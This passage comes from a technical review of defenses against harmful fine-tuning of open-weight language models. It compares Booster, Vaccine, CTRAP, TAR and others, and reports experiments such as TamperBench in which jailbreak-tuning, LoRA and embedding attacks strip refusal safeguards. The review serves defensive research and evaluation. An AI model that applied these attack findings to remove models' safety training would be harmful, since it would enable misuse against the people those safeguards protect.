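Booster's penalty depends on how much the harmful loss falls, so the loss itself need not be high. A model whose loss falls from 5 to 4 incurs a penalty of 1 before it is multiplied by λ, while one whose loss falls from 2 to 1.9 incurs 0.1. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model, but its loss then fell more slowly. Booster needs harmful answers during safety training, though 50 examples worked about as well as 5,000.

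In the comparison of Booster with Vaccine, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on movie reviews mixed with 10% harmful examples. The table gives the share of answers to new harmful prompts that a moderation model judged unsafe.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
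| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Booster did much better than Vaccine with 1,000 examples and hardly affected accuracy on the reviews. But even in these original results, both defenses weakened as the datasets grew. With 2,500 examples, Vaccine had lost nearly all its benefit, and the Booster model gave unsafe answers about half the time. Each model was trained for 20 passes over its data, so the larger datasets involved more training steps as well as more harmful examples.

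### Four related defenses

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA; Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) first runs a trial attack to find which safety examples a model tends to forget. It then trains a model to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights, sampling more often from whichever group of examples, forgotten or remembered, the model currently handles worse.

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop a model from quickly relearning hazardous biological knowledge that earlier training had suppressed. Their method, which Zloczower and colleagues call SAM-unlearning, uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to keep the knowledge suppressed under the worst weight change of a fixed size.

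*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting copy to respond to ordinary conversation by repeating the word "error". The released model should behave normally, but harmful fine-tuning should push it toward this repetition.

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee. They expect harmful fine-tuning to suppress these fluent answers and so damage the model's general abilities.

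### Two strategies and four templates

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses, including these six. An attacker who wants a useful harmful model needs it to comply with harmful requests and to remain capable. Twelve are *anchoring* defenses, which try to prevent the compliance. The other three, CTRAP, SDD and SEAM, are *self-destruction* defenses, which let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's capability. SEAM does this by training the model so that its gradients on harmful and ordinary data oppose each other.

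They also sort the defenses into four templates by how each represents a future attack in its training loss. In the table, L_align is the loss on safe answers and ordinary tasks, L_c is the part of L_align for ordinary tasks, L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and θ′ is the model after a simulated attack.

| Template | Training loss | How it represents the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
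| Robust region | worst L_align(θ + δ) for δ within a limit, plus λL_c(θ) | A change of limited size | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ), where R penalizes usable harmful representations | The representations present during the defense | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where R penalizes an unwanted result of the attack | One or more simulated training steps | Booster, CTRAP, TAR, MLAC |
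| Coupling | L_align(θ) + a term linking harmful and ordinary behavior | A link learned from examples | SDD, SEAM |

The strategy and the template are separate choices. Booster and CTRAP both simulate one harmful step, but Booster asks that harmful loss barely fall, while CTRAP asks that the model stop working. CTRAP's objective is

f(w) + λ C(w − α∇h(w))

where C is the loss for predicting the word "error" throughout an ordinary conversation. Minimizing C at the simulated point teaches the model to collapse there, while f keeps the released model working.

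Some defenses could fit more than one template. AntiDote, which trains against generated adapters, is classified under the robust region but discussed as a simulated attack. SAM-unlearning's limited weight change could also represent an attacker relearning the suppressed knowledge. The templates are most useful for identifying what a defense trained against, and the argument about why protection fades starts from that.

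### Does the argument hold?

Zloczower and colleagues' argument has four premises:

1. Each defense trains against a limited model of the attacker.
2. Nothing keeps an attacker within those limits after release.
3. Enough training takes the model beyond them.
4. Beyond them, the protection no longer applies.

If all four are true, a defense that resists a short attack should resist less as training continues.

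Most of the objectives contain an explicit limit: ρ in Vaccine, one step of length α in Booster and CTRAP, and 64 simulated steps in TAR. SDD has no comparable number, but it still relies on a link between two behaviors that the model learned from a finite set of examples.

Much larger limits can reduce task accuracy or weaken the defense. Raising Vaccine's ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the unsafe share from 54.4% to 44.2% but cut task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Raising Booster's α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the unsafe share from 8.3% to 72.4%, which was worse than the 31.8% with no simulation (α = 0).

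The premise about enforcement holds for open weights but may not hold for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the number of passes and reject a dataset that consists entirely of harmful examples. Vaccine, Booster, VAA and CTRAP were all designed for such a service. A defense that lasts 500 steps could be useful if customers never get more than 500, though the provider would have to test that limit on its own models.

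It is also very likely that ordinary training leaves the region these defenses simulate, although Zloczower and colleagues did not measure this. A rough estimate for Booster uses its default step length of 0.1. A rank-32 adapter on two attention matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B would have about 16.8 million trainable numbers. AdamW, the optimizer used in these experiments, can change each of them by about the learning rate in a single step. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the whole step could have a length of

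0.00001 × √16,800,000 ≈ 0.04

A few steps in roughly the same direction would therefore pass the simulated point.

But this estimate makes the fourth premise harder to accept as stated. Booster's model still gave only 8.3% unsafe answers after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so its protection must have extended well beyond the one step it simulated. Similarly, MLAC simulated 16 steps and resisted a 1,000-step attack. A limited simulation can therefore produce lasting resistance, but only an experiment can show how long it lasts.

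Protection also does not always fade as training gets longer. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on movie reviews with 10% harmful examples, harmfulness rose with longer training both with and without VAA, but the gap between the two models hardly changed over the range tested.

| Passes over the data | Unsafe, ordinary safety training | Unsafe, VAA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 14.6% | 13.1 points |
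| 3 | 31.7% | 19.2% | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 32.9% | 20.0% | 12.9 points |

This test was short, with about 625 steps and 100 harmful examples, so its result is consistent with the defense failing under a larger attack. It also shows why a defended model should be compared with an undefended one after the same training. A rise in harmfulness means the attack is having an effect, but the defense is losing its benefit only if the gap between the two models shrinks.

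Zloczower and colleagues use a nearly flat stretch in the harmful loss to illustrate one way protection could fade. Suppose an attacker has to move a weight by 1 across a stretch with a slope of 0.01, after which the slope becomes 1. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, each step on the flat stretch moves the weight by 0.001, so crossing it takes 1,000 steps. Moving the weight by another 1 takes about 10 steps. A 500-step test would end halfway across the flat stretch and find almost no damage, even though the loss drops steeply further on.

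AdamW, however, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so in the example it would cross the flat stretch in about 10 steps. Making the harmful gradient smaller may therefore give little protection when all the training examples are harmful. It could help more with mixed data, where ordinary examples produce larger gradients and determine the scale of each step.

Yi and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B weakly support this explanation. In two of their attacks, an undefended model gave unsafe answers about 22% of the time. Booster reduced this to 12.9% when the harmful examples were mixed with movie reviews, but only to 16.4% when all the data were harmful. Neither Yi and colleagues nor Booster's developers tested the role of AdamW directly.

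With 500 harmful examples and no ordinary ones, the unsafe share on Gemma-2-9B was 65.5% without a special defense, 58.0% with Vaccine and 66.9% with Booster. It was much lower with CTRAP, but it also rose with the number of harmful examples, from 2.5% at 300 to 7.2% at 400 and 11.3% at 500, the largest number tested.

The argument for self-destruction defenses depends on whether training can separate the behaviors that the defender tried to link. An attack on SDD has to make the coffee instructions less likely after a harmful question, but not after a question about coffee. Chen and colleagues prove that harmful training can reduce general ability under certain conditions in a simplified model, but not that it must do so in every language model trained with SDD.

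CTRAP has a similar gap between the simulated collapse and a real attack. One attacked model did repeat "error", as intended, but the plotted collapse loss is hard to interpret. Yi and colleagues treat a rise in this loss as a sign that the trap is working, even though their formula gives a lower loss to a model that predicts "error" more reliably. Measuring the model's answers and abilities is therefore more informative than that curve.

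### The 72 attacks

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. They then trained each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three passes over the data (3,375 steps), once at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 runs on defended models, along with 12 on the undefended models.

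Each model was saved at 21 points during training, spaced more closely near the start. At each point, the model answered 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total. The first checkpoint had the same weights as the released model, so it served as the baseline.

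Harmfulness rose between release and the end of fine-tuning in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defenses made almost no difference. The defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The result for Llama-3.1 is stronger evidence of failure than the count of 72, because a defense that let harmfulness rise only from 0.01 to 0.03 would count toward that total even if an undefended model reached 0.50. The final comparison with an undefended model rules out that possibility for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate. The other runs varied, so they don't show that every defense became useless on every model.

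In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same stage of training as in the undefended model. Many models therefore became harmful without needing three passes. Each step in that first pass also introduced new harmful examples, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of continued training from the effect of more data. It does show that a defense that resists a few hundred harmful examples may not resist several thousand.

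The defenses had some advantages in this test. They were trained on BeaverTails data from the same source as the attack data, though with different examples, and the attacker did not target any particular defense. The same attack training procedure still weakened defenses that worked in quite different ways.

### Reading harmfulness and capability together

These results from the highest learning rate show why the two measurements need to be read together.

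| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.363 at its peak, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, since the model became more harmful and more capable on the tests. With CTRAP, the model lost about seven points of capability but still gave useful harmful answers. CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse into repeating "error", but such answers would score close to zero on StrongREJECT, so the model had not collapsed in this way.

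With VAA, Qwen3 became harmful, then somewhat less so, and by the end of training its capability was no better than guessing. Three of the four tests generally offer four options, so random answers would score about 25% on those and more on TruthfulQA, where several options can be correct. The final model might be of little use to an attacker, but an attacker can save earlier versions and choose whichever is most useful. One would therefore have to check the model's capability when its harmfulness peaked before crediting VAA with preventing misuse.

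VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate and checkpoint. But VAA had reduced Zephyr's capability to 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. The attack lowered it by only another 0.047. These results could mean that VAA made harmful behavior difficult to learn, or that it damaged abilities the model needed for useful answers. Either way, honest users would have a less capable model even if nobody attacked it.

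Evaluations should therefore compare capability after an attack with three other scores. Comparing it with the defended model's score at release shows how much the attack damaged the model, and comparing it with the original model's score at release shows how much the defense reduced capability. Comparing it with the undefended model's score after the same attack helps separate damage caused by the defense from damage that any model would suffer. All three comparisons are needed to show that a self-destruction defense's intended mechanism is working.

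Multiple-choice accuracy can still understate the damage to a model, as it did with TAR. The StrongREJECT score partly makes up for this because it is based on written answers, but it covers only harmful requests. Neither measures whether a model can still write working code or a coherent explanation.

### How far the result extends

Each of the 72 runs used one random seed. The three learning rates are different attacks, so they do not show how much results would vary between repeats of the same attack. Small differences between defenses, including the 0.013 gap on Llama-3.1, may be due to chance. Repeating the runs with other seeds would be particularly useful for VAA on Zephyr, the main exception, because one more successful attack could change that conclusion.

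The attack used one dataset and trained only on harmful answers. An attacker might preserve more capability by adding ordinary examples, while a customer of a fine-tuning service might hide fewer harmful examples in a larger dataset. A defense that holds for all 3,375 training steps might still fail later. At some early checkpoints, the learning rate was still warming up on a schedule designed for the full run. An attacker who planned a shorter run could use a different schedule and might succeed sooner.

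Zloczower and colleagues chose settings for Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning by considering both harmfulness and capability, but used the last saved versions of Booster and CTRAP. They used the same capability questions to choose settings and to report results. They also adapted SAM-unlearning to suppress harmful answers in general, whereas Fan and colleagues had designed it to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how well the original method keeps that knowledge suppressed.

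The experiment did not test RepNoise, TAR, neuron freezing, layer freezing or projection. RepNoise and TAR appear in the survey, but none of the six defenses tested was an information-removal method. Testing freezing and projection would require a separate experiment in which the provider of a fine-tuning service applies them against a longer attack.

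## Testing many defenses under one protocol

The 72-run experiment tested six defenses against the same attack. *TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, ran nine attacks on 21 open models and searched for the strongest attack settings against each model. On every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while preserving most of the model's ability. Five of the models had published defenses. Of these defenses, only TAR clearly lowered the highest harmfulness score that attacks reached, but it had cut the model's accuracy on a general test by more than half before any attack.

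### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Hossain and colleagues looked at how developers had evaluated TAR, Vaccine, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training. They checked for three common measures of safety and found that no two of the four defenses had been tested with the same one.

The amount of attack data also affects the result. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness reached by the strongest attacks rose from 0.63 to about 0.70, with similar losses of ability. A defense would therefore look better if it were tested against the smaller dataset.

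Some models have little refusal to protect. Lee and colleagues left Mistral-7B-Instruct out of their study because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests before any attack. Results also depend on which judge scores the answers. Across 91,090 answers to harmful requests, their phrase matcher and Llama Guard disagreed on about one in ten. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe.

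Papers also differ in how much ability a model can lose before they stop counting the attack as successful. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful result of full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B, the resulting model's MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. A researcher who counts that as a successful attack will report a weaker defense than one who requires the attacked model to remain useful.

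### Nine attacks and a limit on lost ability

Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on ordinary text, one with a LoRA adapter and one without, to simulate accidents. Two more do the same with harmful examples, and a fifth uses harmful examples in French. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with wording typical of jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusal). The ninth, an embedding attack, changes the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of its weights.

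An automated search chose the settings for the 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model, 6,720 in all. It varied the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 1,024), the prompt format and, for adapters, the rank. Only results within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy counted. Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack with fixed settings because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. This attack did comparatively little damage to the larger models, but a search might have found a stronger version.

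They report each model's worst score across all attacks and its average score across the malicious ones. They think the average also reflects how much an attacker might need to search, but an attacker who has read the results can start with the attack that worked best.

One type of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker gained little from the more elaborate method. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test with LoRA, where harmfulness reached 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

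### Which defenses helped

The five defended models were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each released by the developers of its defense. Besides TAR, LAT and representation rerouting, the defenses were ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusal directions during training, and CRL, which trains the model to group its representations of harmful prompts together.

CRL helped against accidental loss of safety from fine-tuning on ordinary text, after which average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85, and their worst scores were 0.87 and 0.88.

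TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. It also preserved some actual refusals. Its average refusal rate after malicious attacks was 0.38, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model and at most about 0.13 for the other four defenses. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It gave no option letter in 22% of its answers, but a grader that accepted answers without a letter raised its score only to 24%, so formatting explains a small part of the loss.

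The 10% limit works poorly for a model this damaged, because it is relative to the defended model's own score. On the 560-question test, an attack on the undefended model could lose about 25 correct answers and still count, while an attack on the TAR model could lose only about 10. Chance differences could therefore exclude some successful attacks on TAR. Reporting the defended model's score alongside the original's, as Hossain and colleagues do, at least shows how much the defense itself lowered the score.

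In a second experiment, they applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended for models of this size. Under malicious attacks, the averages for Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were all within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

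The remaining two defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, damaged the models' abilities the most. CTRL rewrites training data to make it safer, and T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that perturbs only selected layers. With either defense, the Llama models scored 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing, yet their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Re-implementations can misrepresent a defense. When Hossain and colleagues trained on CTRL's data without its rewriting step, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell to 3%, so the data or the training settings probably caused the collapse. RSN-Tune, which trains only a model's safety neurons on refusals, showed no benefit against ordinary fine-tuning in their checks, but the developers' own code gave the same result. In a check on Llama-2-7B, Booster cut harmfulness after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03, so its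 failure in the main test is hard to blame on faulty code.

### How much the judge changes

StrongREJECT comes with two judges. One is a general language model prompted with a rubric, and the other is a smaller model fine-tuned to predict the rubric's scores. Hossain and colleagues used the first for their main results and repeated the comparison with the second. The table gives average harmfulness after malicious attacks.

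| Model | Rubric judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.62 |

CRL had no benefit with one judge and a benefit of 0.06 with the other. A difference of that size between two papers could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge, even if both used StrongREJECT.

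A low score can also come from poor answers. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, but their refusal rates were nearly the same, at 0.12 and 0.10. The smaller model scored as safer mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. Papers should therefore report the refusal rate and the quality scores separately.

Some apparent gains are also smaller in the worst case. Qwen3-4B's average score under malicious attacks was 0.08 lower than its base version's, but its worst score was only 0.04 lower, at 0.85.

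### Tuning a defense against a weaker attack

Several of these defenses were designed to resist weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. They searched for the settings of Booster and of a version of TAR that best resisted this attack, then searched again for the strongest attack on each tuned model.

With tuning, Booster reduced harmfulness after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR tested reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss of ability. After the full LoRA attack, however, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every defense and setting.

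The result on Qwen could matter to a fine-tuning service that limits the number of steps and screens out most harmful examples. The provider would have to tune the defense on its own model, because the same procedure helped much less on Llama.

### Measuring the whole attack

TamperBench keeps one result from each search, which leaves out how long a safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They multiply safety by capability at each point t and integrate over the run:

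TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

They call this the tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

In an invented example, two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety falls from 0.75 to 0.30 when the safeguard fails. Both end with a product of 0.18, so a test at the end would not distinguish them. If one fails after 100 steps and the other after 400, their averages are about 0.23 and 0.40, so the integral does reflect the delay.

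The ranking of eleven models is harder to interpret. Phi-3-mini came first, at 0.358, although it had no added defense. Of the defended Llama-3-8B models, LAT scored 0.321, representation rerouting 0.297 and TAR 0.145. The undefended model used for comparison was a different version, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.316. LAT's lead of 0.005 is too small to count as a benefit, since changing the batch size alone moved Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.022.

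TAR came last because its average capability was only 0.144, despite a safety score of 0.917. That safety score means the model answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would get about 25% right, so the model probably often failed to produce a valid answer. The formula counts such failures as safety on the hazardous questions and as lost capability on the other tests. Multiplying the two scores keeps a broken model from ranking highly, but a developer would still need to see both to know what went wrong.

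### Knowledge the model never learned

Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's rank may come from its high-quality synthetic training data. They connect this to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which proposes making open models resist tampering by filtering the data used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its knowledge.

RepNoise and TAR start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, and later training on other data brought that knowledge back. If filtering keeps the material out of the training data, there is no such knowledge to bring back, so an attacker would have to find the missing text and train the model on it.

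Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it cannot fix an existing model, and it depends on the filter catching the right documents. It also cannot replace refusal, because a model can write a fraudulent email using ordinary knowledge of language and business, which no developer could filter out. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing material in a prompt. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards based on refusal, so TamperBench doesn't show how filtering would compare under the same search.

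### What better tests would have caught

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR in 2024 and recommended several standards for evaluating defenses. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed five checks for defenses based on locating a safety mechanism. The table matches each recommendation to a failure described earlier.

| Standard | Proposed by | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
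| Repeat attacks with different random seeds | Qi and colleagues | Attacks on RepNoise and TAR that failed in one run and succeeded in another |
| State which attacks the defense covers | Qi and colleagues | A broad claim for TAR, although adapters defeated it |
| Report the worst case | Qi and colleagues | The successful adapter attacks hidden in TAR's average |
| Measure safety and ability in several ways | Qi and colleagues | TAR's collapse on school mathematics, which MMLU mostly missed |
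| Design attacks for the defense | Qi and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Layer freezing and the deletion of an update's two largest terms, both of which ended with no refusals |
| Report the range in which the defense works | Lee and colleagues | A freeze that held on Llama at five harmful examples and failed at 100 |
| Test harmless requests | Lee and colleagues | A repair that restored 98% of refusals but also refused 66% of harmless prompts |
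| Compare with a matched control | Lee and colleagues | Projection that did no better than plain shrinkage against two adaptive attacks |
| Give the defender a warning sign | Lee and colleagues | A detector that flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs |

TamperBench meets some of these standards. It reports the worst case, limits how much ability the model can lose, and searches far more settings than most papers do. But its attacks are general, so a defense could score well without being tested against adaptive attacks.

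The search also picks the highest of up to 40 noisy scores, which tends to overstate how harmful the chosen settings are on average. Repeating every trial with five seeds would take 33,600 runs. Repeating only the strongest attack on each model, with new seeds and new test questions, would take fewer runs. Scores on most models are so high that these repeats would probably not change the overall result, but they could reorder defenses whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

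Because defenses can face attacks other than fine-tuning, it is important to state which attacks each one covers. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that tampering without any training can also weaken defenses built to resist fine-tuning.

Some of the checks matter more in one setting than another. A warning sign is useful to a provider that can inspect a customer's adapter and refuse to deploy it, but the developer of an open model usually won't see the adapters that others train. A defense that does no better than its matched control may still be useful to a provider, but a simpler method would work as well.
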